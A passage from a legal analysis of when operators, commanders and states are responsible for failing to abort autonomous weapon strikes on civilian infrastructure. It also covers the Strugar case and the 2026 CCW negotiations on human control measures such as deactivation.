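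An operator who honestly misreads the data, as the crew of the Vincennes did, usually lacks the knowledge that these crimes require. Heller, who also questioned the case for human control, has argued for using autonomous weapons partly because of human failings in targeting. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes the idea that mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them, will always leave gaps in accountability.

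### Failure to abort as evidence

According to Bo, Knut Dörmann, who wrote a commentary on the Rome Statute's war crimes, holds that failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime only to the extent that it shows an intent to attack civilians or other protected people or objects. If an operator launches a drone at a waterworks and ignores three clear warnings that the army has left the site, a court may infer that the waterworks was the intended target from the start.

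This approach avoids the dispute over draft Article 28, because the crime remains the original attack. It is limited when the operator's intentions change after launch, because ignoring a warning proves little about an operator who launched in good faith and only later decided not to care. Dörmann's approach would also leave out most reckless operators. Bo considers this a serious gap because she expects reckless or negligent failures to stop these weapons to be more common than deliberate attacks on civilians.

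The unit's records of the attack are important evidence, and they can also clear an operator who tried to abort it but could not.

### Orders not to abort

An operator may have stayed passive because a commander told them to. Article 33 of the Rome Statute accepts obedience as a defence only if the operator was legally obliged to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The ICTY's statute was stricter and allowed obedience only as a reason for a lighter sentence.

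The defence of superior orders depends a good deal on when the order came. A standing order to seek permission before aborting is not manifestly unlawful, since most of the attacks it applies to may be lawful. An operator who followed it, called the commander and got no answer before impact would have a reasonable defence, although the order was unwise. The operator's conduct is much harder to defend if the commander says during the flight that the station now supplies only the hospital, but orders the operator to let the weapon hit it anyway.

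An order that would cause excessive harm is less obviously unlawful. Two officers can disagree about whether a blackout would be excessive, and the operator may reasonably assume that the commander knows more about the military advantage. But the operator commits the crime in point (iv) only if they know that the harm will be clearly excessive. Someone who knows that will struggle to claim that the order looked lawful, so Article 33 adds little protection beyond the definition of the crime itself.

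A commander might also try to remove the operator's duty by reserving the power to abort. That could work under Britain's wording, but not under Sassòli and Quintin's test, which Bo adopts, because the operator would still have a working abort button. A separate defence of duress may apply if the commander threatens the operator, but only if the threat is of imminent death or serious bodily harm and the operator does not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they are trying to avoid.

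### Blaming an operator who had no real control

An operator with an abort button is easy to blame. The supervisor of twenty drones described earlier learns that a blackout has cast doubt on every strike, but has time to stop only eight. A prosecutor could truthfully say of any one of the other twelve that the operator had time to stop it, even though there was never time to stop them all. A fair test of whether the operator could have intervened would have to consider the whole workload, including the time needed to notice and understand each warning. It would also have to guard against hindsight, because a warning buried among nineteen other video feeds looks obvious once investigators have isolated it.

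Bo thinks it would be unfair to blame operators unless they had a clear duty to act and could affect what the weapon did. She therefore wants a treaty that obliges states to ensure meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, with specific duties for named roles in national law and rules of engagement. She endorses a description of such control as a "responsibility attractor", because it makes someone answerable for the attack. Without real control, however, the person held answerable would be a scapegoat. An army could assign all the duties to a junior operator in writing but leave them no time to perform any of them.

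The opposite danger is that an army builds a weapon nobody can stop, so that nobody can be guilty of failing to stop it. *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* warns that a lack of human control would lead to impunity. That seems too pessimistic if Gaeta is right that the user always performs the attack. Someone who sends an unstoppable drone into a city, knowing that it will hit civilians, can be guilty for launching it. But proving what they knew is difficult when the weapon's behaviour is hard to predict.

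It is also hard to blame the programmers. Gaeta points out that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, while programmers usually work in peacetime and without a particular war in mind. She suggests that the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 might one day become a personal duty for those involved, but says the idea still needs examination.

### A proposed crime of negligence

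War crimes rarely cover carelessness, so one solution is a new offence. In *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, Vuletić (2025) proposes "Negligent Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems". It would apply to the people and organisations responsible for designing, deploying and controlling fully AI-driven weapons if their negligence caused unlawful harm or a substantial risk of it. He wants states to adopt this or a similar crime in their national laws and to harmonise the wording.

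One of his reasons is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. Another is that scholars have written mostly about soldiers and commanders, and much less about negligent manufacturers and developers. He also cautions that a human operator does not make a weapon safe, and can increase the risk if the operator lacks training or the information is too complex.

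If the offence covered weapons with a human supervisor, it could apply to the operator who never looked at the repair crew's lorry. It could also apply to the officer who assigned that operator twenty drones, or to a company that sold the weapon knowing its abort command often failed. Because a substantial risk would be enough, a prosecutor could sometimes bring charges before a strike killed anyone.

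Soldiers could object that the offence would punish them for ordinary errors made in seconds and under fire. Courts could partly answer that objection by comparing the operator with a reasonable person who had the same training, workload and information. It is harder to ensure that designers are prosecuted too. The log records the operator's actions, while evidence about the design may be in a company's confidential files or a classified weapons review. If investigators could not obtain those documents, most of the people convicted could be operators, even though the offence was meant to spread responsibility more widely.

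## When are commanders and states responsible for a failure to intervene?

Under superior responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. If an operator supervising twenty drones commits a war crime by letting a strike happen, the officer who assigned all twenty to that operator may also be guilty, even if the officer was far from the controls. The state may owe reparation for the same strike whether or not a court convicts anyone.

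### What a prosecutor must prove against a commander

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to require commanders to prevent and, where necessary, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Under Article 86(2), commanders remain responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take "all feasible measures within their power" to prevent or repress it.

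Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, an ICC prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, repress it or refer it to the authorities. The crime must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. "Effective control" means the material ability to prevent or punish the crime, so rank alone is not enough.

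If an operator has ignored abort warnings on several flights, a commander who has received reports of this has the information that Article 86(2) describes. A commander who never asked for reports might escape liability under that article, but not under the Rome Statute if "should have known" implies a duty to find out, as Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. Civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, get more protection, because they are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them.

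In its warrants over the strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid, the ICC alleges that the Russian commanders ordered or committed the crimes, or are responsible under Article 28 of the Rome Statute for failing to exercise proper control over their forces.

### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Some lawyers would apply command responsibility to the weapon itself, so that a commander could be guilty of failing to prevent a "crime" by a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias, who make this case for autonomous malware, argue that a commander's relationship with it "resembles and replicates" the relationship with a soldier, because malware and soldiers both act with some independence inside a system of command. A commander who can supervise the malware, change its instructions and shut it down has effective control over it. The commander may lack that control if the malware acts within nanoseconds, enters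 a closed network as Stuxnet did, or pursues a goal outside its orders.

Much of the article describes what a careful commander would do. Commanders could not plead ignorance of the technology, and would have to question what the weapon reported. If better software for telling civilian networks from military ones was available and they didn't install it, a court could find that they should have known what would happen. If they learned that the weapon was about to attack a civilian network, they would have to recode or deactivate it. If they could no longer reach it, they might even have to warn the enemy that it was there. For malware loose in a power grid, that could mean telling the enemy's engineers which controllers to disconnect.

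Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates. She points out that commanders can withdraw any weapon or limit where it operates, but that this doesn't make a rifle a subordinate. The ICC's signs of effective control include the power to promote and discipline, which makes sense only for people. Commanders also have a duty to punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, which they couldn't do if the culprit were a machine.

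Spadaro also objects that superior responsibility depends on someone else's crime, and a machine cannot form the intent that a crime requires. Buchan and Tsagourias think the harmful act is enough. They argue that if a soldier kills civilians but is excused because of a mental disorder, the commander may still be guilty of failing to prevent the killings. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine always lacks intent.

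This stems from an older dispute about what the commander is guilty of. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the view that commanders answer for neglecting their own duty, which makes the subordinate's state of mind seem less important. Spadaro reports that most scholars and judges now hold commanders responsible for the crimes their subordinates commit. On that view, it would be hard to justify convicting a commander of a war crime that no human committed.

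Spadaro describes the present law better. The rival theory would also work least well where it is most needed, because a commander who released malware that nobody could recall would lack effective control over it. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that a reasonable commander would not deploy such a weapon. That is a good reason to blame the commander for the launch, but it doesn't establish control afterwards.

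### When an operator's failure makes the commander liable

Neither objection applies if a human operator commits the crime. Suppose an operator knows that a drone is heading for a civilian waterworks and lets it strike. If a court accepts that this omission is a war crime, the operator is a subordinate who has committed a complete offence. A commander who knew this was about to happen and had time to order an abort is then liable for not ordering one. A commander who learned of it only the next morning must still have the operator investigated.

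The doctrine does not apply when the operator is innocent. Spadaro notes that if a weapon's autonomy prevents its operator from forming the necessary intent, the operator's superior is not responsible either. Perversely, the officer who assigned the twenty drones becomes harder to convict as a superior as the operator's workload grows, because a busier operator is less likely to have noticed the danger. A prosecutor would have to show that the officer was personally guilty of an unlawful attack, perhaps by ordering the strikes knowing that they would hit civilians.

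According to Spadaro, a weapon's first malfunction may not make anyone guilty of a war crime, but it puts both the operator and the commander on notice of the fault. To avoid responsibility for malfunctions on later flights, the commander may have to ground the weapon until engineers have corrected the fault.

However, a commander who has notice of a problem is not automatically guilty of a crime under the Rome Statute when the next accident happens. Spadaro cites an ICC appeal ruling that the usual standard requires virtual certainty about future events. If a drone has mistaken a civilian pumping station for a military one on one flight in twenty, the commander has a strong reason to ground it, but nobody can be virtually certain that it will repeat the mistake on the next flight.

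### The shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town

The ICTY's case against Pavle Strugar is the closest precedent for a commander's failure to stop destruction already under way. In late 1991 he commanded the Yugoslav army group besieging the Croatian city of Dubrovnik. He ordered an attack on Mount Srđ, the last Croatian position on the heights above the city. His artillery also shelled the Old Town, a World Heritage site with 7,000 to 8,000 residents. The judges found that the Old Town contained no military targets.

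The timeline comes from the ICTY's *Case Information Sheet “Dubrovnik” (IT-01-42) Pavle Strugar*.

| Time on 6 December 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:50 a.m. | The shelling begins |
| 6 to 7 a.m. | European monitors protest to the Yugoslav defence secretary, who telephones Strugar |
| About 7 a.m. | Strugar telephones Admiral Miodrag Jokić, his immediate subordinate, but does not order him to stop the attack |
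| About 8 a.m. | The artillery stops firing at Srđ, to protect the advancing troops, and turns its full force on Dubrovnik |
| 11:15 a.m. | A cease-fire begins, but Strugar's order reaches only some units |
| Soon after 4:30 p.m. | The shelling has largely stopped |

The shelling killed two civilians and damaged 52 buildings, destroying six of them. Strugar's lawyers blamed a captain, saying he had attacked on impulse after losing a soldier during the night. The judges found this entirely false, because staff officers had planned the assault the previous afternoon.

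The judges did not find that Strugar had ordered the shelling of the Old Town. They also acquitted him of aiding and abetting it, partly because he had issued a cease-fire order, even though it was ineffective. They found him guilty because he failed to stop the shelling and punished nobody afterwards. He had the authority and the means to find out at 7 a.m. whether his guns were hitting the Old Town, and to order every unit to stop. The infantry never received an order to halt the assault on Srđ, so both sides kept firing after 11:15.

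In its trial judgment, the ICTY (2005) sentenced Pavle Strugar to eight years in prison for attacks on civilians and the destruction of cultural property. It also noted that the Yugoslav army's own instructions treated officers as accomplices if their failure to act against offenders contributed to repeated crimes.

Both sides appealed, and the prosecution won an important point about what a commander must know to be held responsible. The trial judges had held Strugar responsible only from about 7 a.m., when he had notice of a "clear and strong risk" that his guns were shelling the Old Town. On appeal, the ICTY (2008) held that this test was too strict and that a commander has "reason to know" once he has information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Strugar had such information by midnight, before the attack began. He knew that his forces had shelled the Old Town in October and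 November despite orders not to, that a unit suspected of the November shelling was taking part again under the same commander, and that nobody had faced consequences. The appeal judges added that soldiers are likely to see a failure to punish as acceptance, if not encouragement.

The ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Pavle Strugar* (2008) records two further convictions, for unlawful attacks on civilian objects and for devastation not justified by military necessity. The judges reduced Strugar's sentence to seven and a half years because his health had worsened, and the tribunal released him early, in February 2009.

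A drone commander could face a similar situation. If operators in one unit have twice let strikes on substations continue after learning that the targets were civilian, and nobody has disciplined them, the commander has reason to inquire before sending the unit out again. But Strugar had more than nine hours to act after the 7 a.m. telephone call, so his case applies much better to a night of repeated strikes than to a single drone two minutes from impact.

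The case also began with a crime that the judges could easily identify, because the gunners had deliberately fired at an inhabited town. A commander need only have had "reason to know" of the crime, which is less than the operator must know to be guilty, but the prosecutor must first prove that the operator committed it.

The ICC may also be more cautious. In 2018 its appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in a neighbouring country, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops from a distance. That reasoning offers less help to a commander who watches the operator's video at headquarters and can speak to the operator at once.

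### Responsibility of the state

Neglecting precautions in attack is not an international crime, but Spadaro notes that it can make the state responsible. State responsibility requires only that the conduct be legally attributable to the state and breach one of its obligations. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the conduct can be an omission and that the breach can be of any applicable rule of the law of armed conflict.

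Attributing an operator's conduct to a state is usually simple because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, including soldiers who disobey orders. A state cannot avoid responsibility by showing that an operator ignored the written abort criteria or that the software chose the target. The state can also be responsible for the conduct of a private contractor who supervises the drone if it has given the contractor governmental powers or directs the operation.

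The state's responsibility matters most when several people each hold part of the information. If an analyst reports a hospital's failed generators to the wrong desk, a prosecutor would probably have no case against anyone, but the state may still have breached its duty to stop the strike.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, reasoned similarly in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it inferred that Albania must have known about them and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

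A state is not automatically responsible when civilians die. If unexpected jamming blocked the abort command, the state may have taken every feasible precaution. Bo and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to decide whether an unintended incident is a breach, especially when states disagree about how much human supervision the law requires. A claimant does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law, but must show what the attackers could reasonably have known and done.

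### Investigating a failure to stop

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them before a court. States must also suppress lesser violations, but no treaty expressly requires an investigation every time an operator fails to abort an attack. In practice, a state can hardly tell whether it has a crime to prosecute or a fault to correct without investigating.

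Investigators would start with the unit's log. They would also need the software version, the target profile, the data showing whether the weapon received an abort command, and reports of earlier malfunctions. To judge the commander, they would need the staffing plan and a record of who had authority to stop the strike. Bo and colleagues think that digital logs and audits might make it easier to trace decisions to particular people, but that opaque AI could make it harder to explain what the weapon did. If the manufacturer has updated the software since the strike, investigators may need a preserved copy of the old version to reproduce the error.

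Most of the proof of harm is in hospital files and the grid operator's records, on the other side of the front line. An attacking army that examines only its own data may work out why the drone hit the substation without learning that anyone died.

Armies usually investigate themselves, and the inquiry into the shelling of Dubrovnik shows how this can fail. Admiral Jokić, whose forces had shelled the city, offered to conduct the inquiry, and the defence secretary accepted. The ICTY's appeal judges agreed that the inquiry was a sham, and a majority found that Strugar knew it. Additional Protocol I provides for an independent fact-finding commission, which can investigate only if the states concerned consent. Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019.

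### Why victims may receive nothing

A state responsible for an unlawful strike owes full reparation. This can mean restoring what it destroyed, paying compensation or acknowledging the wrong. If the strike hit a power station, compensation could cover the repairs and any deaths from the blackout that the claimant can prove the strike caused. This may be hard to prove when several strikes contributed to the same blackout.

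States usually owe this reparation to one another. In 2009, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission ordered each government to pay the other more than $160 million, most of it due to the governments themselves. People who sue directly face obstacles. In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed a bridge at Varvarin in Serbia and killed ten people. Survivors and relatives sued Germany as a member of the alliance, but its Federal Court of Justice rejected their claim in 2006, holding that international law gave their state, not them, the right to compensation. Victims who sue a foreign state in their own country's courts may find that it has immunity.

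Some armies pay bereaved families without admitting fault, but families have no legal right to demand payment. The Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage for the war in Ukraine in 2023. It accepts claims from individuals and for damaged infrastructure, and records the claims and evidence, but has no power to decide the claims or pay them.

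## What new international rules on intervention have states proposed?

No treaty in force states whether an operator must be able to stop an autonomous weapon, so for more than a decade governments have discussed writing new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Protocols to the convention already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted a "set of elements of an instrument". The group's mandate left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty or something weaker, such as a political declaration.

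The group worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a version of 5 June 2026 and a draft final report of 7 July among the group's documents. The June version allowed only lawful use of autonomous weapons. It called for people to assess what the law required and to exercise judgement and control suited to the context, though not constant direct control. It also ruled out passing responsibility to machines. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had welcomed that principle in March, when the group was still discussing the December 2025 version.

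These principles would do little to help an operator whose drone is approaching a substation, because existing law already forbids unlawful strikes and holds people and states responsible for them. The July draft was more specific.

### Four measures for human control

The July draft attached four measures to its requirement of human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch lists them in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered to the group on 1 September.

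| Measure | Effect on an attack on a substation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command | A human can assess whether the attack is lawful | Who may abort it |
| Limits on target types, time, area, scale and number of engagements | The weapon spends less time searching unsupervised | How strict the limits must be |
| Only a human can change the target and mission parameters | The weapon cannot switch to another substation by itself | Whether a human can authorise the switch before launch |
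| The ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon | Someone may be able to stop it | How late in the flight, and what happens if the link fails |

The fourth measure would help the operator most, because it would bar armies from choosing drones that cannot be stopped. But an army might argue that a timer satisfies this measure. None of the four requires a live picture of the target or a person to watch it, so an operator could have a working abort command and never learn of a reason to use it.

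States also disagreed about whether the measures were requirements, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a speech-recognition transcript of the debate whose wording is approximate. Israel and Canada treated the measures as tools to use where appropriate, while the ICRC, Bangladesh and others wanted them to be obligations. The ICRC pointed out that the measures were already flexible, since they set no fixed maximum for area or time and the fourth required only that a user *can* deactivate the weapon. The chair proposed an introduction that made the list neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called "quite clever". That introduction would not help a weapons reviewer decide whether to reject a drone without an abort command.

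China had concerns about all four measures. It would have kept the limits on target types but objected to those on scale, duration and area, because different battles call for different methods. It feared that the rule on changing parameters could lead to constant human control. It also suggested that designers include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", noting that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Automatic deactivation is a useful safeguard if jamming cuts the link, but it does not help an operator who still has a working link and learns that a hospital's generators have failed.

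The chair also proposed deleting the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed this, while Norway and Nigeria wanted the limit back. Norway argued that requiring new authorisation after a set number of engagements is a practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent. The requirement would be particularly useful in attacks on a power grid, because a weapon that had destroyed one substation would have to wait for permission to attack the next. The operator could use that time to check whether the grid had any spare capacity left.

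### The ICRC's additions

In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the four measures and start negotiating a treaty in 2027. It also asked them to restore a rule from earlier versions of the rolling text that limited the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

That rule would give the operator a much clearer duty than existing law does. A substation is not a military objective by nature, so an operator who saw an autonomous weapon select one would have to stop it, without first finding out who used the electricity. But the rule would also prevent armies from using these weapons against substations that are lawful targets. The ICRC accepts this restriction because the status of such targets can change before the strike.

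The working paper also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This would protect a repair crew from a drone programmed to attack people, but not patients whose hospital loses power. The ICRC's broader recommendations for a treaty include effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation, and a ban on using autonomous weapons where civilians are present. This second ban would rule out most autonomous attacks on a city's infrastructure, and the other measures would help with the rest.

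The July draft banned the use of autonomous weapons when users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the law requires. This ban could protect civilians before a weapon is launched. A commander who does not know which substation a drone will attack can hardly anticipate which hospitals will lose power. The draft also required tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", which should include jamming if users expect it.

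### Must people be able to act after launch?

The sharpest disagreement over intervention during the September session concerned a proposal by Ireland. It allowed control to be direct or indirect, but required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. No other proposal in the debate came as close to a general requirement that a human be able to stop the weapon.

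Singapore objected that the wording seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. In air defence, it said, a threat may arrive within seconds, leaving no time for meaningful human intervention. Finland, which said Germany shared its concerns, added that every weapon has a point after which people cannot abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence could still do so.

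Both objections are reasonable against a rule that covers every weapon at every moment. They are weaker for a drone flying towards a substation at 30 metres per second, whose operator may have minutes to act. Onboard software also cannot detect a generator failure 15 kilometres away unless someone sends it that information.

Norway suggested a narrower version, under which people would need to be able to act on their judgements, "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". It explained that this did not mean constant control, but that if the law requires a judgement at a certain point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. Norway based its argument on the duty of constant care in Article 57, and criticised the chair's wording for seeming to treat a decision before activation as enough.

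Pakistan explained that if the rule requires only care, a diligent commander has complied "whatever the system was capable of doing", but if it requires capacity, the weapon must also be able to carry out the commander's later decision. The second rule is much more valuable to an operator who has only a veto.

Israel argued that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, plan its mission and activate it, and that existing law does not require a human decision for each use. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only part of a wider set of controls, and that the essential thing is human judgement in applying the law. Israel's approach could be adequate for a ship's gun on the open sea, but where civilian infrastructure is at risk, it would give the operator no new right to an abort command, even if the facts changed an hour after launch.

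Norway's proposal is the most useful. It avoids Singapore's problem, because the law does not require a new human judgement when nobody could make one. It would still leave states to argue about when reassessment is necessary, and it would not require anyone to tell the operator about the hospital.

### What the group adopted

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it a week later to the committee preparing the CCW's next review conference. According to an automatic transcript of the discussion, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, specify how people exercise them, and include measures to support them. Italy noted that control may be direct or indirect. An army could therefore claim that decisions made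 before launch count as control, as Israel wanted.

Several states regretted the deletions. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France listed limits on a weapon's ability to modify its own mission parameters among the missing elements. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye had referred to a clause on such limits just before the final meeting, so the group seems to have dropped or weakened it that evening. France did not list deactivation as missing, but Panama's complaint is broad enough to include it, so it is uncertain whether the fourth measure survived.

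The need for consensus had already led the chair to remove a paragraph the day before the text was adopted. In another transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He left the subject for possible future negotiations.

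The group's definition of an autonomous weapon also limits how far the elements can protect infrastructure. On the last day, in den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its main purpose. A drone able to find its own targets would therefore be covered even if its makers designed it mainly for reconnaissance. But he distinguished a weapon that chooses targets within a category from one sent against a "specific group of targets" that people had determined. A drone that can attack only the three substations its planners picked thus seems to fall outside the definition. Its operator would have to rely on the ordinary rules on attacks, although an abort command is just as necessary.

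Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the report on several conditions. It stated that the elements create no new legal obligations, do not require constant direct control, and use "must" only for duties that each state already has. On that reading, an operator in the Turkish armed forces would gain no new duty from the report. The elements are not binding on other states either, though governments could copy them into their military manuals.

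### A treaty or existing law

States that want a treaty argue that the common understandings of the past decade will have little effect without one. Austria warned that differing national approaches could undermine the law, and that more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. National manuals already differ over how much doubt should prevent an attack, so an agreed rule could make an operator's duty clearer. South Africa also wanted negotiations, but within the CCW, because it feared separate forums would deepen divisions. Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

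The campaign group Human Rights Watch went further in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), which called for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. A ban could give operators a better chance to intervene by keeping some unstoppable weapons out of service, if the treaty defined "meaningful" to include enough information and time. Marta Bo proposes a treaty duty of human control, with national law assigning specific duties to named roles. This would do more to clarify the operator's own position, because an order could then name who watches the power grid and who sends the abort command.

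Russia says that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it has heard no convincing argument for more restrictions. It also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. It considers human control important but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. Under this approach, a state could rely only on checks before launch and give the operator no abort command, even though the operator's duties under Article 57 would stay the same.

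The United States has objected to fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, which fits the flexible standard in its own Directive 3000.09. A Reuters article in ThePrint in March 2026 listed the United States and Russia among the states opposing a binding instrument because they considered existing law sufficient. After the report's adoption, the American delegation asked for a mandate of several years, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Even without a treaty, such exchanges could help operators if armies shared how often abort commands fail under jamming or how many weapons one person can supervise. Armies may be reluctant to share those figures because an enemy could also use them.

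India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. France preferred a mandate to negotiate but was willing to compromise. States therefore disagreed about timing and legal form as well as about the rules themselves.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

The UN General Assembly had already urged CCW members, in resolution 80/57, to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution. The ICRC, as quoted by the Turkish news outlet Anews, described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly can recommend that states negotiate a treaty but cannot bind them to its terms.

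Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the group's text, 66 of them CCW members. At the conference, its count of states supporting a treaty rose above 95, according to Anews. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal that most members support. The United States and Russia were reportedly among the major powers opposing an immediate mandate for binding rules, according to Anews.

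The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is due to recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on immediate treaty negotiations.

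Even if the group recommends a protocol in 2028, the CCW's members would have to adopt it and individual states would have to accept it. Until then, the operator's duty to stop a strike comes from existing law and national orders. States could also negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly, where a few opponents could not block it. But those opponents could refuse to join, and their operators would then not gain a new duty or a better abort command from the treaty.
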